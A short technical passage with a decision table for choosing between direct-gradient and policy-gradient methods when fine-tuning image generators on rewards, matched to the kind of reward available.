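The choice of method should usually depend on the reward. If the reward is differentiable and the reward model fits in memory, a truncated direct gradient takes the least compute to try first. If the available differentiable reward model can't measure the property in question, a policy gradient on a reward that does measure it is the better choice, even if it takes many times the compute.

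| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable preference scorer, many-step generator | DRaFT-LV, or ReFL changed to score finished images | One backward pass per image or little more, and fast learning |
| Differentiable reward that depends on layout | DRTune's stop-gradient or FlowBP | The gradient also reaches the early steps |
| Differentiable reward, generator with one to four steps | Full direct gradient | The chain is short enough to avoid most memory and gradient problems |
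| Object counts, spelling or another rule | Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, or DiffusionRVGE | The rule's gradient is zero almost everywhere |
| A judge that writes text, is too large to backpropagate through, or runs on someone else's servers | Policy gradient | Only the score is needed |
| The generator already succeeds in some of its attempts, and only a few images are needed | Best of eight or more samples | Selection recovers most of the gain without training |
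| Nearly every image for a prompt fails | Easier related prompts or partial credit, then a policy gradient | A group with equal scores gives no signal |
| Variety matters as much as the score | Adjoint Matching with a reward gradient, Reinforce Adjoint Matching without one | Both aim at a reward-weighted distribution |
| A preference scorer and a rule together | Policy gradient on both, with a direct gradient for the scorer as an experiment | The combination is promising but has had little testing |
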